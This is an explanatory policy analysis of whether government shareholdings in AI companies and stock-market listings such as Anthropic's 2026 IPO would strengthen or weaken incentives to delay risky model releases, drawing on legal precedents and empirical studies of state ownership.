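Only Congress could impose the Sanders tax. As of the summer, the bill had one sponsor and had only been referred to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could introduce it again. If it became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it under the Constitution, as the Congressional Research Service warned. They would probably argue that taking half of a company is a seizure of property that requires compensation, even if the statute calls it a tax.

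A donated stake would probably need legislation too. Axios reached that conclusion about OpenAI's offer, because the Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act and no similar law covers AI companies. An existing statute lets the Treasury accept stock donated to reduce the public debt, but the Treasury has to sell the stock and use the proceeds for that purpose. The government also cannot pay dividends to citizens from the Treasury unless Congress appropriates the money.

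One alternative was to put AI stock into "Trump Accounts", according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025 and limited them to broad funds of American shares, so it would have to change the law before the accounts could hold OpenAI stock directly.

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in companies without new legislation, but the legal basis for such deals can be uncertain. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Trump wanted a national sovereign wealth fund, but the White House began collecting stakes one deal at a time when it realised that a fund would require Congress. Cato counted 41 companies, with 15 deals closed and four partly closed. Intel told its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide that its deal was unauthorised or void.

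The legal basis of the US Steel share, Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, would be especially hard to reuse. Section 721 lets the president block or impose conditions on foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Nippon Steel needed the president's approval and accepted the golden share to get it. An American AI company that is not selling itself to a foreign buyer needs no such approval. The Deep Dive reported that constitutional scholars saw similarities to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

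Congress was considering a wider power in late 2026, though not for AI. Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon, until 2037, buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. A similar clause for AI developers would settle whether the government could hold their stock, but a veto over releases would still have to come from the company's charter, a contract or a separate law.

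## Would a government shareholder favour safety?

A government has a better reason than most shareholders to delay a dangerous model, because much of the harm would fall on its own citizens. It also has aims that an ordinary investor lacks, such as winning elections and wars, and shares would give it another way to pursue them. The financial value of a small stake should hardly affect its decisions, but it is much harder to predict how officials would use the power that might come with the stake.

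### The case for a public stake

If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, the government pays for part of the emergency response and loses tax revenue, and its voters suffer most of the rest of the harm. A founder or a pension fund bears only a small part of it. A government also has no clients who might ask for their money back, so it can hold shares for decades and should, in principle, care about a disaster in 2045 as well as next quarter's sales.

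But the officials who vote the shares will have left office long before 2045. The US Treasury sold its last General Motors shares within four years of rescuing the company. A president who backs a six-week delay takes the blame for lost sales immediately, but people may never notice if the delay prevented an attack.

A stake could also give the government a board director, who would hear about alarming test results early, or a golden share, which would let it veto model releases. These rights are the strongest safety argument for a stake, but the argument only supports stakes that include them.

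Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, base their argument on democracy. They ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate, and they fault the Trump administration for buying stakes with almost no public discussion. Giving the public a say could still favour speed, since voters may like cheap and capable AI products. Hindustan Times reports that Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues that AI companies owe the public a return because they built their products on public data, research and infrastructure. His argument supports paying dividends but has little to do with safety.

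### The case against

The most common objection is that the government would benefit from a higher share price at a company it regulates. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group, worries that the government would become less willing to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its shares. *The Shareholder's Brake*, an unsigned newsletter from Scenarica that reports Purser's view, extends the objection to competition. OpenAI can give away 5% of itself, but a small start-up with a safer design has nothing comparable to offer, and a government that held OpenAI shares would have a reason to protect OpenAI from the start-up.

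R Street, a free-market think tank, cites Deutsche Telekom as a precedent. It argues that the large stake Germany kept after privatising the company in 1996 let it lobby for rules that protected its old copper network, so German broadband fell behind Scandinavia's. But the Swedish and Norwegian states also owned large parts of their countries' main telecoms companies, which weakens the comparison. Protecting incumbent AI companies might help safety a little, since a company with fewer rivals loses fewer customers when it delays a release, but it would also keep out any newcomer that was more careful.

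R Street's better example is Renault. In 2015 the carmaker's board wanted to keep one vote per share, although a new French law gave long-term shareholders double votes. The French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and defeated the board's proposal. It had held Renault shares for decades, and used the extra votes this earned it to gain influence over jobs and industrial policy. At US Steel, the Trump administration used its golden share to keep a plant open. R Street fears that officials would use similar power over an AI company to influence what its models tell people.

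Supporters of public ownership can reply that a government can already do all of this without shares. Several episodes in 2026 showed that they are largely right, but the reply weakens their own case, because a government that can already stop a release doesn't need shares to do so.

### How much does 5% change the incentive?

Suppose the government accepted the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered when the company was worth $852 billion. The six-week delay costs the company $2 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm. A shareholder benefits from the delay if its share of that harm (*dH*) exceeds its share of the cost (*sL*). With a 5% stake, the government's share of the cost is $100 million, about what the federal government spends in eight minutes.

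Suppose half of the harm would fall on Americans and the government counts all of that half. Then *dH* is $5 billion, fifty times the loss on the shares.

A government that cared only about its own finances would probably reach the same answer. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of national income, so if Americans' losses reduced taxable income by $5 billion, the Treasury would lose about $850 million. The Treasury also taxes corporate profits at 21%, so if the $2 billion is taxable profit, the delay would cost it $420 million even if it owned no shares in OpenAI, though a loss-making company might not have paid that tax for years. A 5% stake would add a loss of 5% of the remaining $1.58 billion, or $79 million. The delay would then cost about $500 million in total, well below $850 million.

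A longer delay does not change this much. Scenarica imagines a six-month hold that cuts a company's value by 10%. For OpenAI that is $85.2 billion, of which the government's shares would lose about $4.3 billion. A government that counts half of the harm and bears 5% of the cost would gain from the delay whenever it prevented more than $8.5 billion of harm, although society as a whole gains only above $85.2 billion. By this formula the government would be too cautious. (The formula leaves out the model's benefits to its users, which a sensible government would also count.)

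The trouble is that governments do not decide anything by adding up the nation's costs and benefits. Officials decide, and they may care far more about a visible loss than about a disaster that becomes slightly less likely. Let *w* be how many times more heavily an official counts a dollar lost on the public's shares than a dollar of expected harm to Americans. The official favours the delay when

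*dH > wsL*.

With a 5% stake, *w* has to exceed 50 before the official prefers the early release. With the 50% stake proposed in Senator Sanders's bill, *sL* rises to $1 billion and *w* only has to exceed 5.

Several things could push *w* up:

- **Budgets.** Once a government plans to spend the income from its shares, a fall in that income leaves a gap that someone has to fill with taxes or cuts. Alaska has used its oil fund's earnings to pay for part of its state government since 2018.
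- **Dividends to voters.** A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 per American. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, everyone would get about $6, and nobody loses an election over $6. Sanders expects his fund to pay more than $1,000 a year. If the payments followed share prices, a 10% fall in AI stocks would cost a family of four over $400.
- **Political credit.** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the Intel stake partly as a better return for taxpayers than the grants it replaced, and by July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios. A politician who has taken credit for a gain like that will not want to cause the loss.

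The conflict of interest between regulating a company and owning part of it is a weak objection to a 5% government stake in OpenAI on its own, but a fairly strong objection to a fund that sends every household a noticeable cheque.

### What happened in other industries

The best direct evidence on how governments treat their own facilities comes from American pollution and drinking-water law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do similar work under the same rules. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison adjusts for factors including facility size, past violations, local incomes and differences between states.

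| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more |
| Fines after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

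The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. For the two clean-air measures, the difference was about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can bring its own problems.

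Konisky and Teodoro give two explanations. Managers of a public utility often need politicians' approval to raise prices and pay for better equipment. Regulators also find it hard to punish another public body, because a fine takes money from the public they are trying to protect, and the body may have powerful allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, it got Congress to exempt the dam.

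If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, the company would still set its own prices and raise money from investors, so the first explanation would not apply. The second might, because a company that paid dividends to voters would have supporters in Congress, and regulators would know that. But governments owned the facilities in the study outright, so a 5% stake would probably have a smaller effect.

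Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, found nearly the opposite. Among listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017, those with more state ownership scored better on environmental ratings and emitted less carbon dioxide. They improved further after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, especially utilities in countries that relied heavily on nuclear power. The effect was strongest where environmental regulation was weak.

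Both results can be true. A government may use its shares to get something it already wants, such as a greener reputation, while its regulators are lenient with a public water utility that skips its tests. The finding about weak regulation is the best empirical support for a public stake in AI, where American safety rules are still weak. But ratings depend partly on policies and reporting, and a company with excellent policies can still release a dangerous model.

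Studies of workplace deaths bear more directly on safety. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) examined listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013. Companies with a top executive who had held a high government post had two to three times the worker death rate of companies without such connections. None of the connected companies had a publicly reported major safety audit, compared with just under 5% of similar unconnected companies. Adjusting for state ownership did not change the result. Companies did not acquire their connections at random, so the connections may not have caused all of the extra deaths. Still, the pattern suggests that access to officials can matter more than who owns the shares.

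State ownership was not always associated with more deaths. China's small township and village coal mines accounted for 74% of coal-mining deaths in 2005 but only 36% of output, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*. Their death rate per tonne of coal was about five times that of the other mines, which were mostly state-owned. The foundation blames insecure property rights, because owners who might lose a mine at any time had little reason to invest in its safety. This supports the argument that patient owners are more careful, though larger mines may also be safer because they can afford better equipment.

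Tobacco may be the nearest comparison to AI, because the customers and the public suffer the harm while the owner collects the profit. Ethiopia signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004 but took about eleven years to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the state's ownership of the only tobacco producer among the causes, along with a lack of political commitment. In Bangladesh, senior officials have sat on the board of British American Tobacco's local company. People interviewed for *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* thought that these seats and the directors' fees could influence policy. They pointed to the company's favourable taxes and to a head of the national tax authority who had been one of its directors. The interviews cannot prove that the board seats caused the tax policy, but they suggest that a government's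 director may bring the company's view into the government as well as the public's view into the company.

### Stopping a release without owning a share

In 2026 the US government repeatedly influenced AI companies in which it held no shares. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that lets the government examine frontier models for up to thirty days before release, according to Scenarica. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6, which had crossed OpenAI's own high-risk threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the model to about twenty vetted partners and held back the wider release, but said it did not want this to become normal.

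That is very close to the six-week delay, and the government got it by asking. Ordinary shares would have added almost nothing, because shareholders don't usually see test results and can't order a delay. A golden share over releases would have turned the request into a veto, which could have lasted longer than the thirty-day preview, which is shorter than six weeks.

The Pentagon used its power against Anthropic's safeguards, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, then barred contractors from using the company's products in defence work. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*, Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking the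 company would sabotage its own model.

But the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Lin's ruling covered only one. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had challenged the decision by mid-November, but the restrictions on contractors still applied, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

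Shares with real voting power would have let the Pentagon do the same thing more quietly. It had to make formal findings to exclude a supplier and defend them in court, whereas a shareholder can vote against a director without giving a reason. The Constitution would still forbid the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but retaliation would be harder to prove from a vote than from a public announcement. This approach would probably have failed at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust choose the directors, but it might work at a company with dispersed shareholders.

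In November Trump intervened in Nvidia's choice of chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned from the company, the leading maker of AI chips, after newspapers reported affairs with an employee and with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*; IBTimes UK, *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*).

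Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." John Coffee, a corporate governance scholar at Columbia Law School, said it looked as if Nvidia's board was being run "out of the hip pocket of the White House", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. Others, including some employees, were also pressing the board, and Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, so it is unclear how much Trump contributed to the reversal. But the directors had reason to listen to him, because Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips to China.

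Nvidia's board thought the government's assurances had settled the question of national security. The government was also worried about the economy, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). If the government had owned 5% of Nvidia, it would have lost about $50 billion when the company's value fell. The officials assessing the security risk would then have faced a clear regulator-owner conflict, with enough public money at stake to matter.

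### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small public stakes, partly because they could make AI companies more legitimate to the public. Kalash also fears that companies would use the stakes to win lenient treatment from politicians, and so proposes giving the shares few or no votes and placing them in a public fund independent of any ministry that regulates or buys AI.

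**Non-voting shares** would stop a government from electing directors for military or partisan reasons. They would also remove the main safety argument for the stake, because the government could no longer appoint a director who would vote for the delay. The financial conflict would remain, since non-voting shares rise and fall in value with the others. This safeguard would also have made no difference at Nvidia, where Trump didn't need votes.

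**An independent fund manager** would make it harder for a president to direct the shares. But Kalash wants any directors the fund appoints to have a narrow financial mandate, which would give them no reason to protect anyone outside the portfolio. If the fund held only AI companies, its manager would have even less reason for caution than the manager of an ordinary index fund, which also holds companies that a cyberattack might harm. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues found no environmental benefit when a sovereign wealth fund held the state's shares, and they suggest that such funds care more about returns. Lawmakers could tell the manager to consider safety as well, but the manager would then be making policy, and voters would reasonably want some control over that.

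**Separating the shareholder from the regulator** deals with the conflict most directly. The United States does not separate them today. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also decides which chips Nvidia, an Intel competitor, may export to China. No public evidence shows that the shares have influenced those decisions.

China's experience suggests that creating a new agency is not enough. In 2001 it moved responsibility for workplace safety from the ministries in charge of production to a new national body. Enforcement still fell largely to local boards, which often depended on officials whose careers benefited from economic growth. In 2009, more than 83,000 people died in workplace accidents. Many provinces later made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets. Fisman and Wang found that death rates then fell, mainly at politically connected companies,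 though they call this evidence suggestive because provinces chose when to adopt the policy.

In the United States, the heads of a public fund and of a safety agency could answer to the same president. Keeping the two separate would therefore require legal protection against dismissal, and probably a duty to publish the reasons for allowing or stopping a release. Judging the agency's staff by the problems they find would also help.

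Together, the three safeguards would make the government's investment hard to abuse, but they would also stop the government from using it to improve safety. A golden share with no financial value avoids this problem because it keeps the veto. It also sets *s* to zero, so the government loses nothing on the share when a release is late. It does not prevent partisan or military misuse, because a president who can block a release for safety reasons can also threaten to block it until the company drops its restrictions on surveillance. Limiting the veto to named dangers and letting courts review each refusal would reduce that risk.

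By then the share adds very little, because Congress could give a regulator the same power by statute. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposed this in November 2026 for models that pose catastrophic risks. A statute would also cover developers that never agreed to give the government a share.

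## How can a stock-market listing weaken control for a public purpose?

A stock-market listing brings in many new owners, most of whom want a return, whereas a government that took shares in an AI company would be one new owner with political aims. A listing can weaken control for a public purpose by diluting votes, which changes who can win a board election. It also exposes the company to market pressure, which can change decisions even if voting rights stay the same. People often confuse dilution with market pressure, but special voting shares protect well against the first and do little against several kinds of the second.

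### Dilution

Suppose a nonprofit owns 26 of a company's 100 ordinary shares, and the company sells 10 new ones to the public. The nonprofit's holding falls from 26% to 26/110, or about 23.6%. In general, a holder who buys none of the new shares goes from a fraction *s* of the company to *s*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the number of new shares divided by the number of old ones. After five such sales, each increasing the number of shares by 10%, the nonprofit would have about 16%.

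Small changes in voting share can matter if they cross a threshold. With 26% of the votes, the nonprofit could block any decision that needed three quarters of all votes, but with 23.6% it could not.

Selling new shares does not dilute a right to appoint directors if that right belongs to a special share. A holder entitled to elect four of seven directors still elects four after the company sells another billion ordinary shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's share at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares both work this way. Shares with ten votes each do dilute, though more slowly than ordinary ones. Elon Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its June 2026 listing and slightly more than 82% afterwards.

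Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares, some of them non-voting, when it listed in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports a total of about 13.2 billion shares after the offering, so the listing increased the share count by roughly 12%. A shareholder with 26% who bought none of the new shares would have dropped to about 23%. Staff pay could dilute shareholders more than the listing did. The same article reports that employees had 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion stock units that they had not yet earned, which together equal more than a fifth of the outstanding shares.

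A listing can also weaken special rights directly, because companies usually rewrite their charters just beforehand. In early October, loops described four board seats that Anthropic's trust could fill. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the listed company's trust elects only three directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join or leave the board, and the founders will probably control the committee. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as "generally" having authority over a majority of the board, which leaves room for such an exception.

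If the Associated Press is right, the trust's majority depends partly on the people it is supposed to check. In a board dispute over the six-week delay, the trust could count on three directors it had chosen, and the founders could keep the fourth seat empty by withholding consent. Because this change did not come from a sale of shares, judging whether a mission body will survive a listing requires reading the new charter as well as the ownership figures.

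### How markets put pressure on a company

The six-week delay in the earlier example costs the company $2 billion, or about 15 cents for each of Anthropic's 13.2 billion shares. If investors saw the delay as a single event, the share price should fall by about that much. It could fall much further if they thought the delay meant that the company was losing its lead or would keep holding models back.

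After a listing, employees quickly feel a fall in the share price. Before it, they can usually sell stock only when the company arranges a sale. Afterwards they can check the price every day and, once any restrictions on selling end, sell whenever they like. A $10 fall in the share price would reduce the value of the options and stock units at Anthropic by about $28 billion. Some engineers might then press for a faster release or leave for a rival. But tradable shares can also help a cautious employee, because someone who has sold $5 million of stock can afford to resign over a dangerous release.

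The need for more capital gives executives their own reason to care about the share price. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express. It will have to pay with some mixture of revenue, loans and new stock. Raising $50 billion takes about 600 million shares at $83 each, but about 830 million at $60. A company that plans to sell shares therefore has a reason not to disappoint investors in the months before the sale. Special voting shares would keep the new buyers from taking control, but the company would still need to persuade them to buy.

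Listed American companies also report their results every quarter, and six weeks is nearly half a quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Because much of the computing bill is fixed, a delay might reduce revenue without reducing costs. If a delay had removed $2 billion of revenue from that quarter in this way, revenue would have grown by 29% and the operating loss would have been nearly $2.6 billion. Executives could explain the reason, but many investors would see the results before they heard the explanation.

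Activist investors buy a stake, often a small one, and campaign for changes such as layoffs, a new chief executive or a sale of the company. A board listens because the activist may persuade other shareholders to replace directors. Special voting shares remove most of that threat, but an activist can still publish embarrassing letters or persuade directors who already have doubts.

Securities lawsuits let investors recover losses when a company has misled them. Delaying a model is not fraud, but executives could create a legal risk if they told investors that a launch was on schedule after testers had found a problem with the model. If the company then announced a delay and its shares fell, people who had bought shares between the two announcements could sue over the first one. The sensible precaution is to say less about launch dates. It would be worse to launch on schedule despite the problem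 so that the statement stays true.

In a hostile takeover, a buyer offers shareholders more than the market price against the board's wishes. Special voting shares help most here, because a holder with a majority of the votes, or a veto over a sale, can refuse. The holder might still accept for the money. For example, a founder with 240 million shares would gain $4.8 billion from an offer $20 above the market price.

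| Source of pressure | Do special voting shares block it? |
| --- | --- |
| Staff paid in tradable shares | No |
| Need to raise more capital | No, but they keep new investors from gaining control |
| Quarterly reporting | No, but they make it harder to dismiss executives after a bad quarter |
| Activist investors | Mostly; an activist can still campaign but cannot win the board |
| Securities lawsuits | No |
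| Takeover bids | Yes, if the holder wants to refuse |

### Does listing change what companies work on?

The best evidence that listing changes a company's behaviour concerns research. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed with those that filed to list but withdrew and stayed private. A plain comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because a company may withdraw after its research has gone badly, or list just after a breakthrough it would not have repeated either way.

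Bernstein addressed this problem by using changes in the Nasdaq index in the weeks after each company filed to list, while bankers were collecting orders for its shares. More companies withdraw when the market falls in that period, but a brief fall should have little effect on the quality of a company's research several years later, except through the decision to list. Bernstein could therefore treat these market movements as a nearly random influence on which companies listed. As a check, he tested market movements outside that period and found no effect on later innovation.

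Bernstein found that going public reduced the novelty of companies' inventions by about 40%, measured by how many later patents cited each one, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left after the listing and those who stayed became less productive, although listed companies also hired new people and bought inventions from outside. A study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found that companies introduced more innovations after listing, but less groundbreaking ones, according to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015).

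Like ambitious research, safety research may be vulnerable because it costs money now and brings benefits late, if at all. But citations do not measure safety, and a company that takes fewer technical risks might even become safer. Bernstein's findings also apply most directly to companies whose listing could be stopped by a weak market. Anthropic was probably not such a company, since it attracted orders for several times the shares it offered.

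Bernstein also found that the decline was smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. This suggests that fear of losing their jobs makes managers of listed companies more conservative. If so, giving founders special voting shares might reduce some of the pressures in the table that those shares cannot block outright, such as the pressure to meet quarterly targets.

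### Etsy, Danone and Veeva

Etsy, the online marketplace, listed in 2015 with a certification from B Lab for its social and environmental practices. Two years later its shares traded below their offer price. Black-and-White Capital, an investment firm with about 2% of the stock, publicly demanded that Etsy cut costs and asked the board to consider selling the company. Two larger investment firms had also bought stakes. In May 2017 Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within two months it had announced layoffs of more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year it gave up the certification, which it could have kept only by becoming a public-benefit corporation (PBC).

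An investor with a 2% stake in Etsy had too few votes to force the changes, and the company's staggered board would have slowed an attempt to replace its directors. The directors made the changes themselves, and Etsy's poor results gave them reasons to do so apart from the investor's campaign. The share price then rose strongly under the new chief executive, so most shareholders had little reason to regret the change.

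Danone had gone further in writing its purpose into its legal form. In June 2020 the French food company's shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a new French status that put social and environmental goals in its bylaws, with more than 99% of votes cast in favour. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, had championed the idea. In early 2021 two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership because Danone's shares had lagged behind those of rivals such as Nestlé. Artisan held about 3% of Danone's shares and Bluebell much less. In March the board removed Faber from both posts.

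Danone kept its mission status after Faber left. The activists had mainly objected to weak returns, and the board could respond without changing the bylaws. The legal purpose did not protect Faber, the person most committed to it. At Anthropic, an activist could not threaten to vote out the founders, and the trust's directors don't need other shareholders' support to keep their seats. But directors can change their minds about a chief executive without losing an election, as Danone's did.

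Veeva Systems shows that shareholders of a listed company will accept a public purpose if they expect it to cost little. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted to a PBC in 2021, according to Boston 25 News. Nearly all the votes cast favoured the conversion. Its charter names making its customers' industries more productive and creating high-quality jobs as public benefits, and both fit well with selling more software. Veeva was profitable and growing, so the vote is poor evidence of how shareholders would react if an AI company gave up $2 billion to make a model safer.

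### How a listing can help

Listing also gives outsiders more information. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much. A listed company must publish audited accounts, its directors' and executives' pay, and its important contracts. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects that the incentive for transparency may be as powerful as Anthropic's other controls, because investors will ask many questions and the company will want their trust.

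Disclosure rules require listed companies to publish information that matters to investors, which leaves out some of what matters to the public. A listed AI company would not ordinarily have to publish the test results of an unreleased model. If the model sometimes helped a novice break into a network, investors might learn of it only after the release.

Investors can also sue over false statements about safety. Under American law, buyers can recover losses caused by an important false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors usually have to prove that executives lied or were reckless. The State of AI contrasts the stricter rule for prospectuses with the warnings about AI that Anthropic has long made freely, and expects candour to become more expensive for the company.

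Boeing faced such liability in 2022, when it paid $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. The charges concerned statements made after the first of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. The penalty may encourage other companies to be honest, but it came years too late to help the passengers, and the law behind it was meant to protect investors rather than passengers.

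A listing also makes it much easier to sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests of shareholders and the public, because a plaintiff then needs only $2 million of stock. Thousands of funds and many individuals own that much stock in a large company. Shareholders who think the directors have been too generous to the public can sue under the same threshold.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that public investors could make Anthropic less dependent on Google and Amazon. This is partly true. The listing and a private sale alongside it raised about $117.6 billion, and Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. The total is more than three times the roughly $71 billion it must pay over the next twelve months, so Anthropic could afford a delay that costs $2 billion without asking a cloud company for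 help.

Anthropic raised about $26 billion, or 22%, of the new money from its chip and cloud partners. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC bought non-voting stock at the same price as the public. Anthropic still has to buy its computing power from such companies. Having more shareholders has diversified its sources of funding much more than its sources of computing power.

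### What SpaceX's listing gave Musk

SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its June 2026 offering at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Musk gave up almost no control. Before the offering, he held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reported that he would hold more than 82% of the votes afterwards under the amended prospectus.

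Musk's job is even safer than that percentage suggests, because only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, and he controls that class. New Class A shares can therefore reduce his percentage of the general vote for years without making him easier to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's charter also lets him run businesses that compete with the company.

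Activists and hostile bidders can do little against SpaceX's controlling shareholder, and the company has no body that could object to his decisions on behalf of a mission. The listing gave him far more money to develop AI. It didn't take control away from a public purpose, because xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status before SpaceX absorbed it.

SpaceX had a net loss of $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Unless its businesses start to cover their own costs, the company will need money from new investors, and even Musk will have to care what they think.

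### Anthropic's warnings and early trading

In Anthropic's October filing, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks to investors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In many of the warnings, Anthropic presents safety as good business. It wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation could hurt the company. It added that an accident at another AI company could also hurt it.

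Other warnings concern real safety tradeoffs. Anthropic told investors that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that lowered the near-term value of their shares, according to NDTV Profit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company also disclosed regularly making judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to make those calls.

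These warnings could help a cautious executive, because an investor who sued over the six-week delay would have trouble claiming to have been misled about the possibility, and the shares may already be a little cheaper because of that risk. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to anything. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its development of more capable models unless the rest of the industry did too. A company with that policy could still delay one model for six weeks, but it would be much less likely to give up its lead.

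David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objects that Anthropic wanted investors' money to develop ever more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Full disclosure protects potential investors because they can decline to take the risk, but the rest of the public doesn't have that choice.

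Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. Reports of the total differ because the offering grew. Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares on November 18, worth about $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic reported 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, or $119.5 billion including the private sale to its partners. About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders. Freedom Bunker identifies them as the seven founders, who each sold about $280 million of stock and kept far more.

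Anthropic's shares rose 17% on November 19, their first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

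Anthropic's widely quoted value of $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading includes stock options and shares set aside for future staff. The shares that already existed were worth about $1.3 trillion.

The price rose by at least $37 between its low point and December 4, about 250 times the 15 cents that the six-week delay should cost each share. With swings that large, nobody could tell from two weeks of trading whether investors were valuing Anthropic's shares lower because of its public purpose. The swings also changed the value of employees' stock substantially within a few days. Executives who watched the price closely could easily give too much weight to a movement that had nothing to do with their decisions.

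### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. It had not chosen a listing date, and said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or possibly earlier if business was good enough.

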